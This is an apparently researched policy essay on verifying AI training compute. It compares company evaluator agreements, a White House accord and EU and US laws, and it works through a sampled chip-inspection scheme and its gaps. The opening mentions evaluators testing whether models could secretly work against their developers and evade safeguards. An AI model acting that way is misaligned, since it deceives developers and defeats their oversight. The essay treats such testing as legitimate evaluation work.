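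Apollo Research will examine whether selected models, including unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, will run two assessments of alignment and monitoring that focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training to help find faults.

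Someone with this access could learn a good deal about training compute, even though none of the four assignments asks for it. For a model that uses all its weights on every token (a word or part of a word), engineers use a simple rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens processed in training

An evaluator could get the number of weights from a saved copy of the model and the number of tokens from the training records. A model with 500 billion weights that processed 10 trillion tokens would have needed about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, as much as the 90-day run on 10,000 chips in the earlier example. The evaluator could compare the developer's figure for a run with this estimate, which does not depend on counting chips. This method underestimates the compute used for reinforcement learning, because producing the attempts the model learns from also takes computing power.

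However, such an estimate would cover only the run that the evaluator had been shown. METR is focusing on the largest reinforcement learning run, but it relies on OpenAI to identify that run. To confirm independently that it is the largest, METR would need to know what all of OpenAI's clusters were doing, including those the company rents. OpenAI's list of resources does not include chip inventories or data centre visits, and ITPro's account of the four assignments does not mention work for government customers. The contracts may contain more detail on either point.

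OpenAI presents the assessments as a source of public reporting, although the arrangements differ. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and will also publish what it discovers. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, so developers have no direct financial hold over it. They do give it access to their models and free use of them, which it needs for this kind of work. METR has also evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without involving either company, which was possible because anyone can download the models' weights. It cannot do the same with OpenAI's leading models.

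Anthropic's progress is harder to judge. METR lists a partnership assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 dated 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay. But METR had worked with Anthropic on an assessment as early as March 2023, so the new entry does not show that evaluators had begun working inside the company.

OpenAI calls the four agreements a first phase and promises longer embedded engagements later. ITPro's report mentions no minimum term or notice period, whereas the IAEA normally gets notice before it loses access to an American site. If an AI developer reduced an evaluator's access without announcing it, the public might notice only that the next report was less detailed or never appeared. Companies do revise their public commitments. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic revised its pledge to pause development.

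### The White House accord

The third arrangement covers more companies in less detail. President Trump signed it with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The document is a single page, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, and has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its main provisions, under which each company promises four layers of control:

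- Internal controls will "monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team will check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
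- An independent committee of the board of directors will receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and see that the company deals with what they find.

None of these provisions mentions chips, data centres or the amount of training compute. They apply to models during training, so an auditor would presumably have to look at some training runs, but the auditor's task is to assess the controls. If a company has an alarm that goes off when a model in training tries to reach the internet, the auditor could test it and truthfully report that it works without asking how many runs the company carried out that year or how large they were. The company also decides what its controls are meant to do, at least until there are common standards.

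The four layers may not cover secret work, even though they contain no national security exclusion like the one in the American nuclear agreement. That agreement needed an exclusion because it gave the IAEA a right of access. The accord gives no outside body such a right, and a company can settle the auditor's access to government projects in a private contract.

Companies choose their own auditors too. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. California has gone further, with new laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). OpenAI has said that its agreements with the four evaluators support its commitments under the accord, so the embedded evaluators may also supply some or all of its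 external assessment.

The auditors report to the board committee. The provisions do not require the company to publish these reports or send them to the government, even though one of their stated aims is to give customers and the public confidence. After the signing, Trump suggested that about ten people would join a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise", according to WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. He did not say what information the committee would receive.

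On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set dates. CNA reported the details from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
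| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The auditors are thus due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have only the company's own plans to audit against. The commitment on the board committee is weaker than the others because the companies only "aim" to hold the meeting by the end of January. They agreed to coordinate their work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed the need for standards for auditing the controls, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*. If the Forum writes those standards, the companies will have helped set the criteria for their own audits. Working together may also bring the companies legal trouble, and Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

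A company can abandon the accord simply by ceasing to follow it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no enforcement mechanism, and Trump himself called the accord "morally binding". The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law. Until then, a company that left would mainly face embarrassment, which could be considerable after signing beside the president and its largest competitors.

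Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest cloud companies, did not sign the accord, although Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI. Nvidia signed, and under the accord it promises to control and audit its models. The accord does not cover Nvidia's chip sales, although its sales records would be among the most useful documents for compute accounting.

### What the law requires and what it may require

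The European Union imposes the clearest duty to report training compute. Under Article 52 of its 2024 AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The developer must also record the computing resources and time used for training in technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can request. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Developers report on one model at a time, without listing their chips or sites, and Ansari found that the figures come from the developers themselves. The Act does not cover AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

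American states use compute mainly to decide which developers a law covers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer has to calculate its own total to know whether the law applies, but the reports it must then file cover safety plans and serious incidents. Crowell & Moring describe a similar pattern in other recent state laws, which require transparency plans and incident reports. Illinois also requires safety audits.

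Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, proposed going further in July 2026 with two bills that King & Spalding analyse. One of them, the Secure AI Act, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. They would have to hand over the weights and the software needed to run the model, or face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The NSA could offer guidance but could not block the release. Developers would also have to list the model in a public registry run by NIST.

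The bill would turn a company's choice into a duty, but it would not make training compute any easier to verify. It defines a frontier model by its performance on dangerous tasks and sets no compute threshold, so nobody would have to declare how much compute a model used. The duty also begins only when a company plans a release, so a model kept for the company's own research would seem to fall outside it, however large the training run.

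Warner's second bill, the Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, would require every data centre with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more, whether or not it ran AI, to report its electricity and water use, backup power and other details to two federal agencies. The agencies would publish the reports every year, and confidentiality clauses in private contracts could not prevent disclosure. Of the measures described here, this comes closest to a public list of large computing sites, which would help a verifier check whether a company had left a data centre out of its declaration.

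The list would still have gaps. A site with nearly 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could stay just below the reporting threshold, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's figures for power demand. If its chips ran like those in the earlier 90-day example, it could complete a training run of almost 8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly eight times the European threshold. Reports on larger sites would include their electricity use, but not the number of chips, the owners of the models or what the chips were doing.

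King & Spalding thought neither bill was likely to pass in its current form before the end of the congressional session. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Warner's party has since won majorities in both chambers, but it is unclear what form the party's AI legislation will take. Any bill that has not passed by January must start again in the new Congress.

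Export controls already produce some of the information missing from the safety arrangements. According to Lau and colleagues, licensing records released in November show that the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for the technology company Tencent. None had shipped by then, so the figure counts approvals rather than chips delivered. Nvidia has also announced that some overseas cloud providers must verify where its chips are. These measures cover chips that go abroad, but not those in the American data centres where the companies that signed the accord do much of their training.

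The table compares the arrangements and laws. "Not stated" means that the published terms do not cover the point, though a private contract may.

| Arrangement | Who checks | What they may see | Who receives the findings | How a company can end it | Coverage of compute and sensitive work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | CAISI and other US agencies | Models before and after release, often without safeguards | The company and US officials | Not stated | Chips, sites and total compute not stated; classified testing possible, but no stated check on government work |
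| White House testing framework | Not published by September 2026 | Models offered for cybersecurity tests | Not published by September 2026 | By not offering a model | Not published by September 2026 |
| OpenAI's evaluators | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Selected models, code, data and monitoring systems | OpenAI and, through reports, the public | Not stated | One run's compute could be estimated; chips, sites, company total and government work not stated |
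| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators | Internal access promised; details not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| White House accord | An auditor the company hires | Whatever is needed to assess its controls | The company's board committee | By ceasing to comply; no enforcement mechanism | No mention of chips, sites, total compute or government work |
| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission | Declared compute for each model above 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | Cannot opt out while the Act applies | Covers compute per model; no list of chips or sites; excludes purely military and national security systems |
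| Secure AI Act (proposed) | NSA | Weights and software before release | NSA, which sends guidance to the company | Could not opt out if releasing a covered model | No compute threshold; no count of chips or sites |
| Data Center Act (proposed) | Federal enforcer unspecified; states could enforce | Electricity, water, backup power and land use | Federal agencies and the public | Could not opt out at 25 megawatts or more | Covers large sites; no count of chips or training compute |

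## The case for beginning with declared civilian sites

No arrangement AI companies have accepted so far is known to give an outsider the right to count chips. Gradualists would add that right in small steps. A host would declare some ordinary commercial data centres, a verifier would check a few of them, and both sides would use the experience to decide whether to go further.

### Why start small

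Gradualists compare a limited scheme with the realistic alternatives. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, described an arms control treaty for AI as "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If he is right, a government that insists on complete accounting from the start may get no verification for years. A limited scheme then only has to be better than nothing, which is much easier than being good enough to enforce a treaty.

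Such a scheme can also begin while rivals distrust each other. China Daily reports Chan's argument that the United States and China can reduce shared AI risks without broad trust or any compromise on national interests. Though he was not writing about inspections, his argument suits a scheme in which the host picks the sites, because the host risks only what inspectors could learn there. The nuclear record gives some support, since the Soviet Union's agreement with the IAEA took effect in 1985, when the agency was already inspecting American plants. Neither superpower had to trust the other for this, although both were admitting an international agency rather than each other's officials.

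Another reason to start early is that inspection takes practice. Inspectors have to learn how to check thousands of chips in a hall that has to keep running, and operators have to learn which records to keep. The United States signed its nuclear agreement in 1977, and more than three years passed before the IAEA first chose plants to inspect. The non-proliferation system took decades to build and still has significant gaps, as Ansari notes, while rapid AI progress puts governments under pressure to move faster. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue that the United States should speed up work on verification technology now. They are unsure whether slowing the riskiest AI research would do more good than harm, but they think their preferred way of slowing it would be impossible without preparation. A government can accept this reasoning even if it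 has not decided to limit AI.

Opening even a few sites to checks might also make developers less likely to race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses informal checks at chosen data centres, outside any treaty. Developers who can see that their rivals are following a norm would feel less pressure to break it for fear of falling behind. Checking a few sites would also take far fewer monitoring devices than covering a whole country. But the checks will not reassure developers much if they suspect that their rivals' most important training happens elsewhere.

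### What the nearest advocates propose

Most people who favour gradual steps want something milder than inspections. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call for technical experts from the two governments to meet regularly and compare how they test models and reduce risks. They would postpone "red lines" and restrictions on model releases until gradual confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust. They do not propose inspections, and they reject a binding treaty as the goal. They also oppose trading concessions, and prefer what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, in which each country does what it already thinks sensible and tells the other about it.

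A voluntary offer could fit that description better than a negotiated inspection treaty. Two AI powers could each independently offer to open a few sites, much as the United States and the United Kingdom announced separate nuclear offers in 1967.

In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) suggests beginning with designated contact points in each government for AI emergencies, which could grow into more formal crisis channels. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also proposes a joint technical working group and meetings of scientists in third countries. Even the contact points would be an advance, because before the November summit, according to VOA, communication about AI incidents had relied largely on senior officials contacting each other directly.

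The Safe AI Forum published the paper by Shih and colleagues on 24 November 2026. Its twelve American, Chinese and other authors examine how governments could turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. They discuss three complementary ways to check such claims, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and consider how the United States and China could develop methods that both would trust. They do not present the methods as ready for use, and some are more mature than others. Finding arrangements that both countries would accept will take more research, testing and discussion with the authorities and companies concerned.

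Krawec comes closest to the nuclear model. She examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a country's nuclear programme and asked whether each could have an equivalent for AI. She judged them on their technical difficulty, the institutions they would need, the political will behind them and how soon they could start. Her results for three of the tools show how feasibility falls as the demands on the host grow:

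- She rates a public database of news reports, patents, company announcements and shipping data as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent.
- She rates voluntary reporting as medium. Developers would publish more than they do now, such as summaries of their compute use, and the threat of legislation might persuade them to. No inspector would check the figures.
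- She rates detailed hardware inventories as low, because she assumes a central body with the power to compel companies to submit them.

A voluntary scheme would avoid part of the last obstacle, because participating hosts would hand over their inventories by choice. Someone would still have to receive each inventory, keep it secret and check it. For a first trial, an accredited auditor could do this. Avellar and Grunewald name such auditors among those who could check exported chips, using methods they believe could be in place in about a year.

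*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) offers the most detailed staged plan. Companies would first notify their own governments of large training runs, and auditors would later receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres were being used. An International AI Agency would grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes. It would begin with model evaluations and would not try out audits and inspections of data centres until its fifth phase. The plan is not entirely voluntary, because countries outside the system could not import the most advanced chips.

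None of these writers applies the voluntary offer model to AI computing. Krawec lists voluntary offer agreements among those states make with the IAEA, but does not examine how they work. The scheme below is therefore a reconstruction that combines the IAEA's procedure with measures other writers have proposed for data centres. Its figures are invented to show how the steps fit together.

### The declaration

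Suppose a host has ten large AI data centres. It considers three of them too sensitive to open but is willing to declare the other seven, which hold 150,000 chips in total. For simplicity, all the chips are one type, with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s.

The declaration needs to be detailed enough for someone to prove it wrong. "About 40,000 chips in the north of the country" would be almost impossible to disprove, but a list of serial numbers by rack (a cabinet that holds several servers) would be easy to test. The IAEA asks for similar detail about nuclear material. Krawec explains that a plant's inventory gives the material's type, quantity, exact location and physical form, and any changes since the last report.

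The host could fill in a form like this for its largest site, site A, covering a period of 90 days:

| Field | Entry for site A | What the verifier could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Location, owner and operator | Address and company names | Land records and satellite images |
| Chips by type and serial number | 40,000 installed, 500 spare | The manufacturer's sales records and the chips themselves |
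| Layout | 1,000 racks with 40 chips each | A walk through the building |
| Network, storage and cooling equipment | Itemised list | A walk through the building |
| Power supply | About 40 megawatts | The electricity company's meter |
| Changes since the last declaration | 600 chips replaced | Delivery and repair records |
| Large training runs | One, on 30,000 chips for 60 days | Computer logs and electricity use |
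| All other use | Hours spent on customers, experiments, repairs and idling | Computer logs |

The form should list spare chips because a host could otherwise hold back a few thousand as "spares" and install them elsewhere. The declaration gives the size of the training run but not the data or the model's design, which the verifier does not need to count chips.

The verifier would receive the form in confidence. Before travelling to a site, its staff could compare the form with the kind of public information that Krawec wants to collect in a database. If a local newspaper had reported that site A was getting a 70-megawatt power connection, staff could ask about it at their first meeting.

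### The eligible list and the selection

Next, the host puts its seven open sites on the eligible list. If the scheme follows the British and American nuclear model, the host also tells the verifier that it has excluded three sites for national security reasons, without saying where they are. This reveals very little more than not mentioning them, as the French and Chinese model would allow, and it commits the host to a total of ten sites. If somebody later found an eleventh, the host would have to explain a false statement rather than an omission.

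How a host builds its data centres today affects how many it can open to verification later. Scher and Thiergart suggest a rule against putting AI data centres on military installations, where visitors might pick up secrets unrelated to AI. They would also keep AI chips apart from other large computing, because otherwise the building's electricity use would not show how hard the AI chips were working. They rate this separation as highly feasible within one or two years. Such rules would do little for the three excluded sites in the example, but a host planning new buildings could keep commercial training separate from government work from the start.

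The verifier then chooses two of the seven sites. If it drew both by lot, a site with a false declaration would have a two-in-seven chance, about 29 percent, of being visited. A verifier worried mainly about very large training runs might instead always visit the largest site and draw only the second by lot. Each of the other six sites would then have a one-in-six chance, about 17 percent. In this example, the verifier uses the second method and visits site A, with 40,000 chips, and site D, with 20,000.

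The host needs some notice to arrange escorts and cover sensitive equipment. It could not easily replace 40,000 chips in two weeks, but a programmer could alter a log file in minutes. As a precaution, the host could send the verifier a hash of its logs every month, before it knew which sites would be selected. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. The verifier would learn nothing about the contents of the logs, but could later tell whether somebody had changed them.

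### The first visit and the chip count

On the first visit, inspectors mainly examine the building. They compare the floor plans with the actual halls, follow the power cables and network connections to where they enter, and look for rooms missing from the plans. They also agree with the operator on which routes they may take, which instruments they may bring, who accompanies them and which equipment stays covered. The result would resemble the "facility attachment" that the IAEA agrees for each nuclear plant. Much of it could be reused at the next data centre, especially if the same company built both.

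The inspectors then count the chips at site A. Opening all 1,000 racks would be slow and would disrupt the operator's work, so they check a random sample, comparing the chips' serial numbers in each rack with the declaration and the manufacturer's records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes visits to assess the size of a data centre among ten ways of detecting breaches.

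To see how many racks they need, suppose that 5 percent of the racks do not match the declaration. The chance that one randomly chosen rack is correct is then 0.95. The chance that two are both correct is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and the chance that all of a larger sample are correct keeps shrinking in the same way. More generally, if a share f of the racks is misdeclared and inspectors check k of them:

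chance of finding at least one misdeclared rack = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 5 percent of racks are misdeclared (f = 0.05) and inspectors check 59 at random (k = 59), the chance that every rack in the sample is correct is 0.95^59, or about 0.05. The inspectors therefore have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one misdeclared rack.

The number of racks at a site hardly affects how many the inspectors need to check. The formula treats each draw as independent, as if inspectors could pick the same rack twice. An exact calculation for 59 different racks out of 1,000 gives a slightly better figure, 95.6 percent. Site D has only 500 racks, but the inspectors would still check 59. Across both sites they would examine 118 racks, which hold 4,720 of the 60,000 chips.

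The size of the suspected cheating matters much more:

| Share of racks misdeclared | Racks to check for a 95 percent chance of finding one | Chance of finding one by checking 59 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 | 99.8 percent |
| 5 percent | 59 | 95 percent |
| 1 percent | 299 | 45 percent |

If only one rack out of 1,000 were wrong, inspectors would have to check 950 to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. That is rarely worthwhile, because the 40 chips in one rack cannot train a frontier model in any reasonable time. The verifier should therefore first decide how large a discrepancy would matter, then work out how many racks to check.

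The formula also holds only if inspectors recognise every misdeclared rack they check. If a host forged serial numbers well enough to fool them half the time, the effective share of detectable bad racks would fall from 5 percent to 2.5 percent. The chance of detection with 59 racks would drop to about 78 percent, and inspectors would need to check 119 racks to bring it back to 95 percent. The host must also not know in advance which racks will be opened, so inspectors should draw the sample in the hall.

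A clean sample means that inspectors would probably have noticed if 5 percent or more of the racks had been wrong, not that the declaration is 95 percent certain to be true. A sample drawn from the host's own list also cannot uncover racks that the host left off it, so inspectors also need to pick some racks while walking through the halls and look for them on the list. They can also check the electricity meter. With chips similar to Nvidia's H100, site D should draw about 20 megawatts, and a steady 30 would suggest that the building held more equipment than the host had declared.

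### The log review

A verifier who knows how many chips are in a building still knows little about how they are used. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. The verifier therefore asks for the logs, which record when each group of chips was busy and on which job.

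The review works like the stocktaking in a nuclear fuel plant, with chip-days in place of kilograms. One chip available for one day is one chip-day, so site A's 40,000 chips had 3.6 million chip-days in the 90-day period:

unexplained chip-days = chips × days − training runs − other declared work − repairs and idle time

The host logged 1.8 million chip-days for the large training run, 900,000 for answering customers' requests, 600,000 for small experiments and 200,000 for repairs and idle time. These add up to 3.5 million of the 3.6 million chip-days, leaving 100,000, or 2.8 percent, unexplained.

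The verifier can convert the gap into training compute. At 40 percent of the chips' peak speed, 100,000 chip-days would give about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Even at full speed they would give only 8.6 × 10^24, below the European Union's threshold of 10^25, so the gap is too small to hide a training run above that threshold. The same calculation gives about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP for the declared run, a figure the verifier can compare with the total in the host's declaration.

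A false label could hide far more than the gap does. If the 900,000 chip-days supposedly spent on customers had gone into a secret training run, it would have used about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the threshold, and the chip-day accounts would still add up. Electricity use could help somewhat in telling the two apart, because customer demand often follows a daily pattern while training can run steadily for weeks. But a determined host could imitate either pattern. Wasil and colleagues estimate that electricity readings may catch only large violations, and they think inspections probably could not reveal an unauthorised training run unless the chips recorded their own activity.

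Some better tools already exist for less sensitive work. Confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips, protects data while the chip is processing it and can produce a signed record of the software that is running. The Oxford initiative says that it already allows credible claims about low-sensitivity computations on a limited scale, but that extremely sensitive ones would require serious investment in data centre security. An article in Lawfare argues, more optimistically, that confidential computing is probably enough to get verification started, and cites a pilot by OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic that could be used at scale today. The disagreement matters less for a first scheme limited to civilian sites, because such a scheme can begin with ordinary logs and add confidential computing where the chips support it.

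Other tools are at an earlier stage. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes equipment that could be added to existing data centres to build confidence between rival states, but it is a working draft, open to corrections from engineers. Recomputation could also test whether the logged job was the one that ran. For the first round, the verifier can accept the labels provisionally and state in its findings that the host supplied them.

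### Seals, cameras and follow-up questions

Seals and cameras help keep a chip count valid after the inspectors leave. Inspectors could put numbered seals on the doors of storage rooms and on unused racks, and point cameras at the loading bays and other exits that equipment would have to pass through. The cameras would not need to show screens, cabling or the faces of the racks.

Nuclear inspectors can sometimes seal a store of material for years, but in a working data centre chips fail and technicians have to replace them. The operator would therefore keep a register of every sealed door opened and every chip that entered or left, and inspectors could compare it with the camera footage on their next visit. Seals on racks that technicians open every day would soon be useless, because a broken seal would nearly always have an innocent explanation.

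Discrepancies will turn up even at sites with honest operators. Suppose one of the 59 sampled racks at site D holds 32 chips instead of 40. The operator explains that eight went back to the manufacturer for repair, and the verifier asks for the shipping record and checks the serial numbers with the manufacturer. If they match, the discrepancy is resolved, though the verifier may still ask why the register had not been updated. If the operator cannot account for the chips, the verifier can ask to examine more racks.

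The agreement should say how long the host has to answer, perhaps 30 days, and what happens if it refuses. In a voluntary scheme the verifier may have no way to force an answer, but it can record that a question remains open, so that refusing damages the host's reputation even without an international court. Clear questions, such as where eight chips went, also help avoid disputes that nobody could settle, because inspectors can answer them without judging anyone's intent. By contrast, the 2015 pledge between the United States and China not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage was unenforceable because, as Kimmel points out in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, neither side trusted the other to judge its intent.

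### What the verifier may conclude

The final statement should be narrow enough for the evidence to support it. If the eight missing chips turned out to be in repair and no other problem appeared, the verifier in the example could write:

The host declared seven sites and excluded three others on national security grounds. The verifier visited sites A and D, checked 59 randomly chosen racks at each, and resolved the one discrepancy it found. If 5 percent or more of the racks at either site had been misdeclared in a way the verifier could recognise, it would have had about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. At site A, the host's logs accounted for 97 percent of available chip time. The remaining time was too short for a training run above 10^25 FLOP. The verifier did not independently confirm the host's descriptions of the work in the logs.

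The statement supports fairly strong conclusions about the number of chips at two sites, and weaker ones about what those chips did. It does not allow the verifier to conclude any of the following:

- that the declarations for the other five eligible sites are correct, since nobody visited them;
- that the three excluded sites exist in that number, are really sensitive, or stayed under any limit;
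- that the host has no eleventh site and rents no chips abroad;
- that no secret training took place at site A under the label of customer work;
- that sites A and D did not contribute to a larger run spread over several data centres;
- that the host's total training compute was below a given figure; or
- that any model trained at either site is safe.

Readers could easily misunderstand the figures if the statement did not say how much it covered. The two visited sites hold 60,000 of the 150,000 declared chips, or 40 percent. If the three excluded sites held another 100,000, the visited sites' share of all the host's chips would be 24 percent, but the verifier could not know this. The verifier should therefore report only the 40 percent figure and say that it refers to declared chips.

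### Whether a small scheme would grow

Gradualists expect a successful scheme to create demand for more verification. Belfield argues that institutions generate pressure to close loopholes, harmonise standards and stop outsiders from benefiting without contributing. A company that has opened its data centres may want its competitors to do the same. An inspector who has resolved a hundred minor discrepancies can use that experience to show the host's security officials what information does and does not leave the building. The verifier could then ask for usage reports between visits, or visit four of the seven sites instead of two, which would raise each site's chance of being chosen by lot from 29 to 57 percent.

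The nuclear record only partly supports this expectation. The United States widened its original offer after the Cold War, yet by 2020 the IAEA was inspecting only one American site, because it had little reason to spend money on inspecting a country that openly had nuclear weapons. An AI verifier would have a stronger reason to inspect, since its purpose would be to learn about large training runs, but its budget would still need to grow with the list of sites.

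The history of talks between Washington and Beijing is less encouraging. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls that China suspended several military and law enforcement dialogues after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan in 2022. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary tried to use a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel still recommends beginning with the most tractable subjects, but finds China hesitant to offer the openness that arms control depends on. A first verification scheme might therefore have to start with companies or between allies, which would not show whether rivals would accept it.

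At two new sites a year, the verifier would need four years to visit all seven. If the compute used for the largest training runs kept doubling every six months, it would grow 256-fold in that time, and the sites on the original list might no longer be the most important. A gradual scheme could allow for this by setting expansion dates at the start. For example, the host could agree to update the list every six months, add any new civilian site above an agreed size, and review after each round whether the verifier should visit more sites.

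## The case that only complete accounting can verify a limit

The host in the last example let inspectors check seven of its ten data centres. If it had also promised to keep every training run below a limit, it could have broken that promise at one of the other three without inspectors finding anything wrong at the seven they checked. Supporters of complete accounting conclude that nobody can verify a limit on training while a large stock of chips goes unexamined.

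The argument for complete accounting is that a limit covers all of a host's training runs, so the records of one run can't verify it. A verifier can test the claim "We trained this model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP" against the records of that run. But "We trained nothing with more than 10^26 FLOP" is a claim about every chip the host controls, and one hidden run makes it false. A host that means to cheat will also choose the place where detection is least likely. If inspectors would catch a forbidden run 95 percent of the time at an open site and never at a closed one, the host would use the closed site, and the inspectors would have no chance of catching the run.

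### What a verifier would have to establish

Baker and colleagues develop this reasoning into a framework in a July 2025 RAND working paper, which had not gone through formal peer review. The framework covers only "large-scale" computing, meaning roughly what thousands of high-end AI chips can do over several months. The verifier has four subgoals. If the verifier achieves all four, the host cannot have broken the rule on a large scale.

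| Subgoal | How a host could cheat | Evidence that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The chips did the work that the host declared | It logs a secret training run as customer work | Recomputation of random samples |
| The declared work obeys the rule | It openly declares a run above the limit and hopes nobody notices | Calculations and tests on the declared model, data and code |
| Declared sites did no other large-scale work | It leaves a training run out of the logs | Comparison of declared work with chip time and power use |
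| The host has no undeclared large clusters | It fills an unlisted building with chips | Supply records, inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers |

Declared and undeclared computing need different checks because a verifier can recompute only work that the host has declared. Even a perfect match on a recomputed sample is no evidence about what other chips at the same site did. To find undeclared work at a known site, the verifier has to subtract the declared work from what the chips could have done, and elsewhere it has to search for the chips.

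If the host acknowledges a site but keeps it closed, the verifier knows that the site exists, which helps with the last subgoal, but cannot pursue the first three there. A host might also combine smaller violations, doing half of a forbidden run with unexplained time at its declared sites and the other half at a hidden one. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest setting the threshold for each subgoal at half the overall limit.

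### How compute accounting works

A verifier could in principle account for electricity instead of chips, but this would intrude more on unrelated activities, because almost everything uses electricity and AI chips have few uses besides AI.

Counting the chips is the first half of the job. The second is to decide how much of their time the declared work explains. The log review in the earlier example took the host's figures for each job as given, but a host can exaggerate how long a job took. Baker and colleagues describe a check that starts from the number of operations in the job:

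chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × share of peak assumed)

Site A in that example declared a run of 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which occupied 30,000 chips for 60 days, or 43.2 million chip-hours. These figures are consistent if the chips achieved 40 percent of their peak speed. Suppose the verifier believes good engineers would have achieved 50 percent. The same run should then have taken about 34.6 million chip-hours, which leaves 8.6 million unexplained. At 50 percent of peak speed, that would be enough for another run of about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European Union's threshold.

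The host may have hidden a run in the gap, or its engineers may have been less efficient than the verifier assumed. Efficiency ranges from below 1 percent of peak speed to around 90 percent, depending on the task, the equipment and the software. A verifier that assumes high efficiency will raise false alarms about honest hosts, while one that assumes low efficiency will leave dishonest hosts able to hide runs. The verifier could address this by helping the host reach the assumed efficiency, which would also lower the host's electricity bill.

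Sensors outside the chips allow two more methods. The verifier could estimate the number of operations performed by multiplying the chips' energy use by their operations per unit of energy, though that ratio varies with the type of work, the temperature and the chips' clock speed. It could also compare the rise and fall of power use with the pattern the declared job should produce. A host might be able to compress the job into less time while imitating that pattern, but researchers have not yet established how feasible this is.

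### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six largely independent "layers". Each layer, if fully built, could achieve all four subgoals by itself, so a host would have to defeat several at once.

Three of the layers are technical:

- Security features inside the chips, such as confidential computing, would give the clearest view of what the chips did, but their security record is poor. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Flaws in the hardware may be impossible to repair, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.
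- Network taps could copy a random sample of the data that chips exchange, for comparison with the declared work. The strongest version would require manufacturers to redesign equipment that sits beside the chips or in the same package.
- Sensors could measure power use and other physical signs, while trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work. Operators could add these sensors to existing data centres, but the results would have wide margins of error.

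The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. They rely on the difficulty of keeping a large group quiet. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, without counting Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to its first Gemini models. These layers need little new technology, but their reliability is uncertain because a state could restrict a secret project to a few people it had vetted and kept under watch. If AI systems did more of the engineering, such a project would need even fewer people.

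The host of an excluded site can refuse to let anyone install or check sensors and taps there. A whistleblower or an intelligence agency may still learn about the site. Complete accounting would therefore depend on human sources at the places where governments vet their staff most carefully.

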